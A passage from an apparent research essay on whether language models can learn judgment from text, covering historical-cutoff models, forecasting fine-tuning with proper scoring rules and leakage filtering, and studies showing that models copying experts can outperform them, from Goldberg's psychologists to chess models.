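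Lampinen and colleagues then gave a similar task in words to Chinchilla, a language model that had only been pretrained. After four worked examples in which two of the features mattered, it could handle rounds in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had also picked the examples that worked best on the first two features.

These results are a reply to the strongest version of Pearl's argument. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the data in a scientific paper are experimental even for someone who only reads the paper. Text contains many reports of experiments, from clinical trials to accounts of debugging a program, and they often include explanations. In the landfill example, a model could learn more from the auditor's report than from many articles about bad water.

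However, the tests were much simpler than most decisions, with a handful of variables, a short list of possible actions and an expert that experimented almost perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues expect that agents will generally do better if they also learn by acting. They also cite a theoretical warning that imitation can fail when the expert acts on information missing from the record. For example, a doctor may send a frail patient home because the patient's daughter is a nurse. If the doctor's note doesn't mention the daughter, a model may learn that frail patients are safe at home alone.

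### Models trained only on text from before a certain date

One way to test whether a model has learned judgment from text would be to ask it about past decisions whose outcomes are now known. This test is vulnerable to temporal leakage, in which information from after the date of the forecast reaches the model and makes its foresight look better than it is. For example, a current model asked to act as a banker in 2007 has already been trained on text about the 2008 financial crisis.

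Some researchers avoid this by training models from scratch on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion pieces of English text from 1700 to 1913, mostly digitised books. One could ask such a model how likely the Panama Canal was to open by the end of 1914, or what would follow from a bill then before Parliament, and score its answers against what happened.

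It is hard to keep modern information out of a model trained on old documents. Scanned books carry library stamps and modern editors' notes, which Luo and colleagues tried to remove. Later training can also leak modern information, because developers normally use answers from present-day people or models. Luo and colleagues therefore built their model's example answers almost entirely from words in the old documents. They report that another model, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly named the US president of 1936. To check their own model, they measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models with historical cutoffs assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities stayed roughly level.

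Luo and colleagues tested whether TypewriterLM respects its cutoff and how well it does on general benchmarks, but neither test measures judgment. The general results would also make a poor forecasting score hard to interpret. On a set of easy science questions, TypewriterLM got 43% right, against 77% for a smaller modern model. If it misjudged the canal, the reason might be that text doesn't teach judgment, or just that this model had learned too little in general.

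With a single cutoff year, one event can also distort the results. A model with a 1913 cutoff could get hundreds of questions wrong because it failed to predict the First World War, which upset so many plans. Models with a series of cutoffs would give a fairer test. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes one such series, ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could ask each version the same kinds of question and score its answers against the years that followed.

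Good judgment doesn't require discovering new physics. An experienced engineer in 1913, for example, could have given sensible odds on the canal without doing so. Patel, setting out Sutton's side of the argument, wrote that a model trained on text from 1900 could not have come up with relativity. That may be right, but it doesn't show that such a model would lack judgment.

A cutoff date also leaves the outcomes of earlier decisions in the training text, so researchers can use it to test whether reading about old decisions and how they turned out prepares a model for new ones. To measure how much the outcomes themselves contribute, they would have to train a second model on the same text with the outcomes removed, and compare the two. They could easily remove inquiries, obituaries and accident reports, but it would be much harder to find every sentence that reflects the writer's knowledge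 of the outcome.

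## The view that outcomes can be supplied during training

Researchers can use a cutoff date to train a model as well as to test one. Suppose a developer stops collecting a model's training text in June 2024 and is still training the model in early 2026. The text doesn't cover what happened in between, but the developer can look it up. The developer can therefore ask the model to forecast an event that took three months to happen and score the answer a second later, whereas a doctor or company founder has to wait for results.

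People who hold this third view can accept much of Sutton's complaint. They agree that a model needs its expectations checked against the world, but they don't think it has to act in the world to get that check.

### How forecasting fine-tuning works

The steps below follow a question from Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*.

1. The trainer collects events that happened, or failed to happen, after the model's knowledge cutoff. They usually come from dated news or from a prediction market, a website where people bet on future events.
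2. The trainer, or another language model, writes a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it. The example asks whether the Trump administration would suspend or end its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026.
3. The trainer picks an earlier date, here January 15, and shows the model only news published by then.
4. The model reasons in writing and ends with a probability. It does this several times, and because its writing is partly random, the probabilities differ.
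5. The trainer scores each probability against the result, often with the Brier score.
6. The trainer adjusts the model so that the reasoning behind the better forecasts becomes more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.

Suppose the model gives forecasts of 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, and the tariffs stay in place. The Brier scores are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.175. The 10% forecast is 0.165 better than average, and the 70% forecast is 0.315 worse. Training therefore strengthens the reasoning that led to 10% and, by a larger amount, weakens the reasoning that led to 70%. Most researchers in this field make the comparison with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant.

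Training scores only the forecast, not the reasoning behind it. If the model had an excellent argument for 70% and the administration changed its mind at the last minute, training would make the model less likely to reason that way again. The method relies on this kind of luck averaging out over thousands of questions.

### One model and 110,000 questions

In their 2025 paper on outcome-based training, Turtel and colleagues started with a small language model, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, chose a random date when each question was open, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They then had a language model write another 100,000 questions from news articles.

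The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions, such as whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on February 19. The researchers measured the Brier score and calibration error. To calculate calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten groups by stated probability, found the gap in each group between the average forecast and how often the events happened, and averaged the gaps. Lower scores are better on both measures.

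| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| After training with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

(ReMax is another reinforcement learning method, which compares each reward with a baseline.)

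Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The trained model also did slightly better than o1, a leading model of the time that was probably ten to a hundred times larger. But its score of 0.190 came from combining seven forecasts on each question. ReMax had reached 0.199 with the 10,000 Polymarket questions alone, so the extra 100,000 questions and the combined forecasts improved the score by only 0.009 in total.

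The researchers also simulated buying one share on every test question, at the market price plus a cent for costs. The ReMax model made $52 on $433 of bets, while o1 made $39. Almost all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions with market prices between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices strongly favored one outcome, betting against them worked no better than chance. A forecaster can therefore be less accurate than the market overall and still add information on questions where the market price is close to 50%.

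Some of the training runs went badly wrong. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the model reasoned that the chance of Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an appearance with Macron was "almost zero" and then answered 0.000. When the researchers removed one step from the algorithm, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but the model sometimes switched into Chinese mid-sentence or wrote gibberish. They added penalties for both in the larger run.

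### Why dividing by the spread breeds overconfidence

The step they removed divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Developers introduced it for tasks such as mathematics, where it keeps updates similar in size across problems. In forecasting it does harm, as an example with two forecasts shows.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 90%, and the model's two forecasts are 0.90 and 0.99. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.0100 and 0.0001, so the bolder forecast wins by 0.0099. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.8100 and 0.9801, and the bolder forecast loses by 0.1701. It wins narrowly nine times in ten and loses heavily the tenth time. On average its advantage is

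0.9 × 0.0099 − 0.1 × 0.1701 = −0.0081,

so training pushes the model back towards 0.90. This is what a proper scoring rule should do, and the figure is just the square of the distance between 0.99 and 0.90. (GRPO compares each forecast with the average of the pair, which halves the number and leaves its sign alone.)

Now divide by the spread. Two rewards always lie equally far from their average, and that distance is their standard deviation. Whatever happens, the better forecast therefore gets exactly +1 and the worse one exactly −1. The narrow wins now count as much as the heavy loss, and the bolder forecast's average becomes

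0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.8.

Training pushes the model towards 0.99, although 0.90 is correct. It also pushes the model's estimate too high, though less strongly, for any other event with a chance above 50%, and too low for any event with a chance below 50%.

Real groups usually contain more than two forecasts, so the rewards don't collapse to +1 and −1, but the bias remains. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed this with a logarithmic reward in place of the Brier score. They invented 20 types of event with known chances and trained a very simple model to predict them. With the division, the model gave 99%, the highest probability available, to every type with a true chance above 50%, and 1% to every type below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

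They then trained a real language model on results from laboratory experiments to predict whether switching off a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The two versions were almost equally accurate at predicting which outcome was more likely, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

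Most later forecasting work omits the division. In the tariff study, Turtel and colleagues also dropped a common penalty for drifting from the original model, because a model that has to balance its score against staying close to the original no longer does best by stating its true belief.

### Keeping the answers out of the questions

Temporal leakage in a test inflates a model's scores. In training, it lets the model earn rewards by finding leaked clues to the outcome instead of learning to forecast.

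*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports how many generated questions survived filtering. The researchers gave 248,321 news articles to a language model, which wrote three questions from each, or about 745,000. They illustrate the method with a question from a later article, about who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model rejected 60% of the questions, mostly because the article didn't settle the answer clearly, and picked the best one where an article had several left. More than 40% of the selected questions still contained the answer in their wording. The researchers rewrote or discarded those and dropped questions with numerical answers or early dates, which left 52,183, or 7% of the original number.

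Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions improved its forecasting after a leak check removed the giveaways, and training on 10,000 questions that had been through every filter improved it more. A large news archive is therefore of little use for this kind of training until it is filtered.

Some leaks come from how questions are selected rather than how they are worded. If a trainer in June collects every settled question of the form "Will the minister resign before December?", the answer is always yes, because the only questions already settled are those where the minister has resigned. A model trained on them can learn that ministers always resign. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also had another model look for news stories that revealed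 something nobody could have known on the forecast date.

The question about Ukraine has a subtler version of the problem. Its writer had read the article announcing the result, so the question reveals that somebody will be confirmed by that date. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used questions written only from news published before the forecast date, and a separate model that never saw the forecasts looked up the results afterwards. This method is safer, but it produces more questions that nobody can settle.

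Repeating a question during training can also leak its outcome. The first time a model sees the tariff question, it has to forecast. The update then moves it towards the correct answer, so when the question is repeated, the model may partly remember what happened. Its best policy is now to state the remembered answer with near certainty, which gets a high reward but teaches it nothing about the next tariff dispute. It may even learn that certainty is rewarded. In their 2025 experiments, Turtel and colleagues found that a model trained on repeated questions "learns the future" and overfits badly, so they showed it each question only once, in order of date. The order matters because news attached to a March question may mention how a January question turned out.

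Later results suggest that a second pass is risky but doesn't always fail. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe from a company that rents out training software, goes through 1,024 questions twice. On later events, the Brier score of Qwen3.8-27B improved from 0.200 to 0.174 in the first pass, then worsened temporarily before reaching 0.171 at the end of the second. GLM-5.3 improved from 0.205 to 0.159 and then to 0.153. Chandak and colleagues made five passes over their questions and found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order. Their questions ask for a name or a place, which may be harder to memorise than a yes or a no. Nobody seems to have tested which of these differences matters.

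### How much a single outcome can teach

A single outcome is a poor guide to what the forecast should have been. If a forecaster gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six and it does, the forecast scores badly even though it was perfect. Telling with reasonable confidence whether a type of event happens 60% or 70% of the time takes about a hundred cases, and no two political crises are quite alike.

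In his Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) tried to measure how much this noise impairs learning. He used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 to train three copies of a small model. He rewarded the first for getting close to the answer. For the second, he treated the answer as a percentage chance, randomly drew a yes or no with that probability, and based the reward on the draw. He rewarded the third only for the format of its replies. After 512 problems, the first copy answered about 75% correctly and the third about 67.5%. The second averaged about 65%, so the noisy feedback was no better than rewarding format alone, and possibly worse.

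He then tried real events. Models trained on final outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question. Models trained to match Polymarket's prices did much better, and even the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, came closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A price is a smoother signal than an outcome, since it can fall anywhere between 0 and 100% and doesn't depend on how one event happened to turn out.

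In October 2026, however, Levy added a note saying he had left the division by the spread in place and believes this weakens his results on outcomes. So the experiments show how easily a trainer can go wrong with only a few hundred questions, but they don't show that outcomes are too noisy to learn from.

Using prices also has a drawback. A price is the opinion of a crowd, so a model that learns to match it is again learning from human judgment, though unusually good judgment. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes a switch in the other direction, from prices to real outcomes. Prices made training more stable at first, but they also introduced limits and biases, so the author moved to real outcomes once the training setup had improved.

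The choice of scoring rule also makes some difference. Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions with five different proper scoring rules, all of which reward honest probabilities. On 965 later questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.186. Training on either the Brier score or the logarithmic score lowered this to 0.165, and the logarithmic score gave slightly better calibration. A rule that mostly rewards getting the right side of 50% lowered the Brier score only to 0.173 and left calibration error almost as high as before (0.095, down from 0.110). Rewarding honest probabilities is not enough if the reward hardly changes between 90% and 99%. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences between the best rules may not mean much.

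### Larger models, better evidence and live questions

The basic result has held for several models. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, better than the 0.211 scored by a model seven times its size. However, the original model was barely better than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25.

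*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 report by the forecasting company Mantic, published by Thinking Machines, began with a stronger system. Mantic had software agents research about 10,000 questions, then trained gpt-oss-120b to make forecasts from what they found. Training raised the model's score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The gain is roughly equivalent to assigning the correct outcome a probability of 69% every time instead of 65%. The trained model scored marginally higher than the best general models in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro.

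Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7. A model seems able to learn more from an outcome if it had some evidence pointing to that outcome. The trained model also made different mistakes from the others, and the best combination of five forecasts included two from it.

The result is harder to interpret because Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while the tournament dates from the second quarter of 2025. News attached to the later training questions could have given the model hints about the test. As in most work of this kind, the test also used events that were already over. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that claims to match the best human forecasters have mostly come from such tests rather than live ones.

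In October 2026, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to search for evidence for its forecasts (*Do Your Own Research*). The model chose its own searches and which pages to read, and its reward depended only on the final forecast. To stop it from looking up the outcome, they blocked prediction markets, removed pages and lines dated after the forecast date, and had another model check each remaining result.

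One of their published examples looks a lot like judgment. The question was whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. The agent had lowered its estimate to 8% when it found an article about current negotiations and raised the estimate to 75%. It then noticed that the talks were going through mediators, while the question required Trump to be there in person. It settled on 20%, and no meeting took place.

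The overall figures are less impressive. After training on 2,113 questions, the model scored 0.254 on 265 new ones, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 but worse than the 0.250 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The market scored 0.189, even though the researchers had chosen questions on which it was undecided. Training lowered the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and its searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25. But in a version without search, calibration error fell by even more, from 0.170 to 0.103, so the gain in calibration probably has little to do with learning to search. In a trial with only 35 questions, *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting* similarly found that the model learned to reason about research but not to find good research.

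Unlike these projects, which all replay past events, *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on events that had not yet happened. At eight each evening, the system gave three small models 500 questions that were due to be settled the next day. The models searched the web and made forecasts, which the system stored. The following evening, it looked up the results, calculated the rewards and updated the models. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration all generally improved over eight days.

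Answers can't leak to the models in this arrangement, because the events haven't happened yet. However, the models could look up the odds on prediction markets, so they may have partly learned to copy those odds. Training also has to wait for results again. On average, 36% of the questions had no available result by the next evening, and the researchers discarded them. Some results were only reported late, but other questions concerned events that organisers had postponed or cancelled. A model that never gets feedback on cancelled events may learn to predict that every event will happen on schedule.

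### Better judgment or better-placed doubt

A forecaster can improve by distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones more accurately, or by ranking events the same way but assigning them more accurate probabilities. Most of the improvement so far appears to be of the second kind.

In the scoring-rule experiment, gpt-oss-120b had a calibration error of 0.110 before training. Shifting its forecasts in each of the ten groups by that group's average error would have lowered the Brier score by at least the square of 0.110, or 0.012. Training lowered it by 0.021. By this rough calculation, a simple correction could have produced more than half of the gain, without any better understanding of tariffs or elections. The correction would have to be estimated from earlier questions, which would make it slightly less effective. The model's ability to rank events improved only slightly. It gave a higher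 probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't in 72% of pairs before training and 75% afterwards.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a separate program that corrects probabilities and did better than fine-tuning for forecasting. It calls for comparing the two with equal data and computing power. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* adds that models fine-tuned this way can be accurate but still poorly calibrated. Reading probabilities from the internal activity of one such model gave better calibration than using the ones it stated.

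The training still has value, because knowing how far to trust one's own guesses is a large part of judgment, and the part Tetlock's experts lacked. Accuracy also improved in some experiments. With the Thinking Machines recipe, GLM-5.3 picked the right side on 78% of questions, up from 73%.

The design of the reward affects which kind of improvement a trainer gets. Chandak and colleagues asked their model for a single answer and its confidence in that answer. Under their version of the Brier score, a model that has a chance *c* of being right and reports *c* as its confidence has an expected reward of *c*². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of only 0.01, which gives the model little incentive to guess. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The researchers then added one point for every correct answer, which raised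 the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11. Because the extra point didn't depend on the stated confidence, the model still maximized its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and both accuracy and the Brier score improved.

The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, is also the best evidence on whether calibration carries over to other tasks. On 302 new questions about world events, it had a better Brier score than the far larger gpt-oss-120b. Its calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to the news, SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a broad set of exam questions). It had apparently learned something general about when its answers were likely to be wrong.

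The improvement in calibration could also have come from the model becoming less confident about everything. Language models tend to be overconfident after the usual later stages of training, so a general drop in confidence would improve calibration on all three tests. A better test would include tasks on which the model had been underconfident, to see whether its confidence went up.

Other results suggest that what a model learns can be fairly narrow. When the same researchers trained a model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, it hardly improved at open-ended ones, and training only on open-ended questions didn't help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The model's probabilities for long-range events became somewhat more consistent overall, but the probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite became less consistent. By contrast, Han and colleagues trained models only on yes-or-no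 questions, and those models also improved at multiple-choice and numerical ones.

### What the supplied outcomes leave out

The forecasts in these experiments cover short periods: 7 to 90 days in the scoring-rule study and the work on search, days to several weeks in *Future-as-Label*, and about one day in FutureWorld. This is hard to change, because a trainer can only use events that fall between the model's cutoff and the present. Training on a question that takes ten years to settle requires a model whose knowledge stops ten years ago, and models with old cutoffs tend to be weak. Nobody yet knows whether practice on short-term questions improves forecasts about the next decade.

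The questions also need clear answers. A trainer can ask whether a well near the county landfill will exceed the legal limit for nitrates by 2007. A future board would want to know whether the board was right to choose the clay liner, but that question is too vague to train on. A trainer can replace it with several precise questions, but choosing them takes the kind of judgment the training was supposed to provide. The filters make the problem worse by removing questions whose outcomes are disputed, ambiguous or slow to be reported, which are the ones where judgment matters most.

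Finally, the forecasts don't affect the events, so a model can't improve its score by making its own prediction come true. But this also means that the trainer supplies outcomes, not the consequences of the model's decisions. For example, hospital records could provide hundreds of thousands of training questions about whether a patient came back within 30 days. A model could learn from them that 40% of patients with a given condition return, and still have no good evidence on whether another night in hospital would have helped.

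## Whether a copy of expert decisions can be better than the experts

A developer could train a model on every discharge decision in a hospital's records and leave out every readmission. The model could still make slightly better decisions than the doctors it copied. Psychologists found this effect more than fifty years ago, using much simpler models of expert decisions.

### A formula that beat the psychologist it copied

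*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists never met the patients. They saw each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and placed the patient on a range from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic.

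For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to match the psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. This formula is a model of the judge, and Goldberg did not use the diagnoses to fit it. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical formula's correlation was 0.31.

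If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped in both groups, the typical psychologist would have rated a psychotic patient above a neurotic one in about 66% of pairs, and the formula in about 68%. The gain is small but fairly dependable, since the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was modeled on for 25 of the 29 psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 79% of the comparisons.

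The formulas did better because people are inconsistent. A bored or tired psychologist may rate a profile differently from an identical one the day before, and that variation has nothing to do with the patient. A formula always gives the same answer for the same scores.

The lens model equation, which psychologists worked out in the 1960s, separates this inconsistency from the other things that limit a judge:

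*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r*ₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the truth.
- *R*ₑ is how predictable the truth is, the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the scores.
- *R*ₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the ratings and the formula fitted to them.
- *G* is how well the judge's weights match the right ones, the correlation between the formula fitted to the judge and the formula fitted to the truth.
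- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge notices something real that a weighted sum misses.

A formula that copies the judge is perfectly consistent but leaves out the judge's further insight, so its accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ. For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ 0.46, *R*ₛ 0.77 and *C* 0.08, so the formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. For the psychologist, the first part of the equation is 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24 and the second is about 0.05, which add up to the reported 0.28, apart from rounding. Copying gained about 0.07 by removing the inconsistency and lost about 0.05 by discarding the insight.

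The equation also shows that copying does not change *G*, so if a psychologist gives too much weight to the wrong scale, the formula that copies them does too. A formula fitted to the diagnoses instead reached 0.46 with the same 11 scores, which corresponds to about 77% of pairs. The 0.46 is slightly too high because Goldberg fitted and tested the formula on the same patients, but with 861 patients and 11 weights the usual correction lowers it only to about 0.45. Removing noise gained 0.03, and fitting to the diagnoses gained roughly another 0.14.

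(The diagnoses were the judgments of other clinicians, so they are not outcomes in the strict sense. The test also measured only how well the psychologists ranked patients, and a correlation reveals nothing about calibration.)

### Better than the typical expert or better than the best

Goldberg's full results show that "better than the experts" can mean two different things.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnoses |
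|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula copying a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Formula copying the average of all 29 ratings | 0.33 |
| Average of all 29 ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate formula copying a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

Copying or averaging the psychologists' ratings easily beat the typical psychologist, but neither the average rating nor the formula that copied it matched the best psychologist. The formula that copied one psychologist came close to the ceiling, but Goldberg could find that psychologist only by checking everyone against the diagnoses.

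He looked for a way to identify good judges without knowing the outcomes. Psychologists' consistency didn't predict their accuracy. Their agreement with the group didn't reliably predict it either, because formulas copying typical psychologists did about as well as the group, while formulas copying unusual ones did either much better or much worse. A trainer who has only the decisions can see which experts are unusual but can't tell which of those are accurate.

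### How often copying helps

The lens model equation implies that a model of a judge is more accurate than the judge whenever the judge's inconsistency reduces accuracy by more than the judge's extra insight increases it. Camerer (1981) compared this condition with results from many studies in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*. He concluded that models of judges improve judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions", so people can use them with some confidence even when they have no outcomes to check against.

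Later reviews also found that models of judges do only slightly better than the judges themselves. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper, covers 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, the judges' correlation with the truth was 0.55 and their models' was 0.64. However, most of the tasks were laboratory exercises with novices. The gain was 0.11 for novices and only 0.01 for experts, because a weighted sum missed more of what was in the experts' judgments (*C* was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices).

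*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only tasks that were closer to real decisions and in which the judges received no feedback. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. The gain was again larger for novices (0.12) than for experts (0.03), though Kaufmann and Wittmann don't consider the difference clearly established. The gain was zero in four tasks that involved forecasting temperature and rain. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, which may leave less noise in their judgments for a model to remove.

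A copy can also benefit from feedback that only the judge received. Goldberg describes a 1961 experiment in which people learned a complicated rule for scoring objects by size, shape and colour, and were told the correct score after each attempt. One person's answers reached a correlation of 0.84 with the correct scores, and a formula fitted to those answers reached 0.89.

A language model can represent more than a weighted sum. It could learn, for example, that a high score on one scale matters only when another is low, and so keep some of the insight that Goldberg's formulas left out. It also copies a great many people at once.

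### Chess models that outplayed their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested what happens when a model copies many players. They trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of online chess games. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. The researchers didn't give the models the rules or the players' ratings. They then calculated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

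The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among the moves it has predicted. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. Close to 0, it nearly always plays the move it predicts is most likely. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

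At a temperature of 1, a perfect copy does what a randomly chosen player would do. Its expected result is the average of the players' expected results, which can't be higher than the best player's. At a temperature close to 0, the copy plays the players' most common choice. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% divide equally among six bad ones. The copy plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, but almost every time at a temperature close to 0, because only 10% of players choose each bad move.

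Zhang and colleagues prove that if playing the move that wins the vote does better than the best expert, the copy does too at any low enough temperature. Even if there is only one player, who knows the right move but sometimes slips at random, such a copy will outplay that player, for the same reason that Goldberg's formulas beat the psychologists. The result also holds if each player understands one kind of position and moves at random in the rest.

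The chess results fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on the weakest players raised the share of its moves that Stockfish ranked best from 23% to 30%. The model's estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding occasional blunders.

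To explain why the third model failed, Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variety in games by players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is something like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess based on three models. They also say that their method removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. AlphaZero, which learned from the results of its own games, did go far beyond human experts.

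A newer chess model gives some idea of how much a model's strength depends on whom it copies. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a model that also learned only by predicting moves, but with no cap on the players' ratings. It scored 89% against the model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on players rated up to 1500, a lead of about 363 rating points. Its developers then trained 14 more versions, each on the moves of one leading player, past or present. Thirteen of the 14 became slightly better at predicting their player's moves, but none gained or lost more than about 40 points in strength. The original was only about 100 points stronger than a program that imitates 2000-rated players, so there was probably much room to improve. So a model can apparently learn a grandmaster's preferences without playing noticeably better.

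### Whether the chess models learned without outcomes

The game records used to train the chess models included the results, but training didn't reward the models for winning. It corrected them in the same way whether they failed to predict a loser's move or a winner's. The result came at the end of each record, so it couldn't help them predict the moves in that game.

The models could still have learned over many games which positions tend to lead to defeat. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal state reflected which side was winning. But training a model to predict moves does not reward it for choosing a winning move over a popular one.

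Chess records also show the consequences of individual moves, not just the final result. If a player leaves the queen undefended, the next move in the record usually captures it. A discharge note ends before any comparable consequence of the discharge can appear. The chess models therefore learned from consequences as well as decisions, even though they were never rewarded for good outcomes. Researchers could retrain them on records without the results to measure how much difference the results made. They could not remove the opponents' replies, because a chess game consists of both players' moves.

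In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can be more accurate than the experts it copies. They trained a small language model on short paragraphs about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts. Each expert had correct beliefs about 20% of the facts and random false beliefs about the rest, and nothing in the text showed which statements were true. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert.

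So in principle, a model can do better than each of its sources without seeing any outcomes, as long as the sources make different mistakes. Abreu and colleagues add that real people's errors are rarely independent, because non-experts often share the same misconceptions.

### Independent errors and shared errors

Suppose five judges each decide cases correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

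10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683,

so a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If the five always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 60% of the time, and four of the judges add nothing.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single judge. Suppose half the cases are easy and each judge gets 90% of them right, while the other half are deceptive and each judge gets only 30% right. If five such judges err independently within each half, their majority is right on 99% of the easy cases and 16% of the deceptive ones. That is 58% overall, compared with 60% for a single judge. Adding more judges lowers the total further, toward 50%, because a very large group is right only on the easy cases.

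Goldberg's figures suggest that the psychologists shared most of their error in weighting the scales. On average, a psychologist's formula had a correlation of 0.68 with the best one. If their errors had been independent, averaging all 29 formulas would have raised the correlation to about 0.98. It rose only to 0.72, and by the same arithmetic, adding more similar psychologists would have left it there.

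*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes other cases like this. In a 1917 study, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. They largely agreed with one another, and a formula reproduced their ratings well, but the formula's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear. In a 1984 study, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. They judged suspicious patients to be more dangerous (a correlation of 0.49), but suspiciousness was unrelated to actual assaults (−0.03). A copy of either group would have repeated the error more consistently than the experts did.

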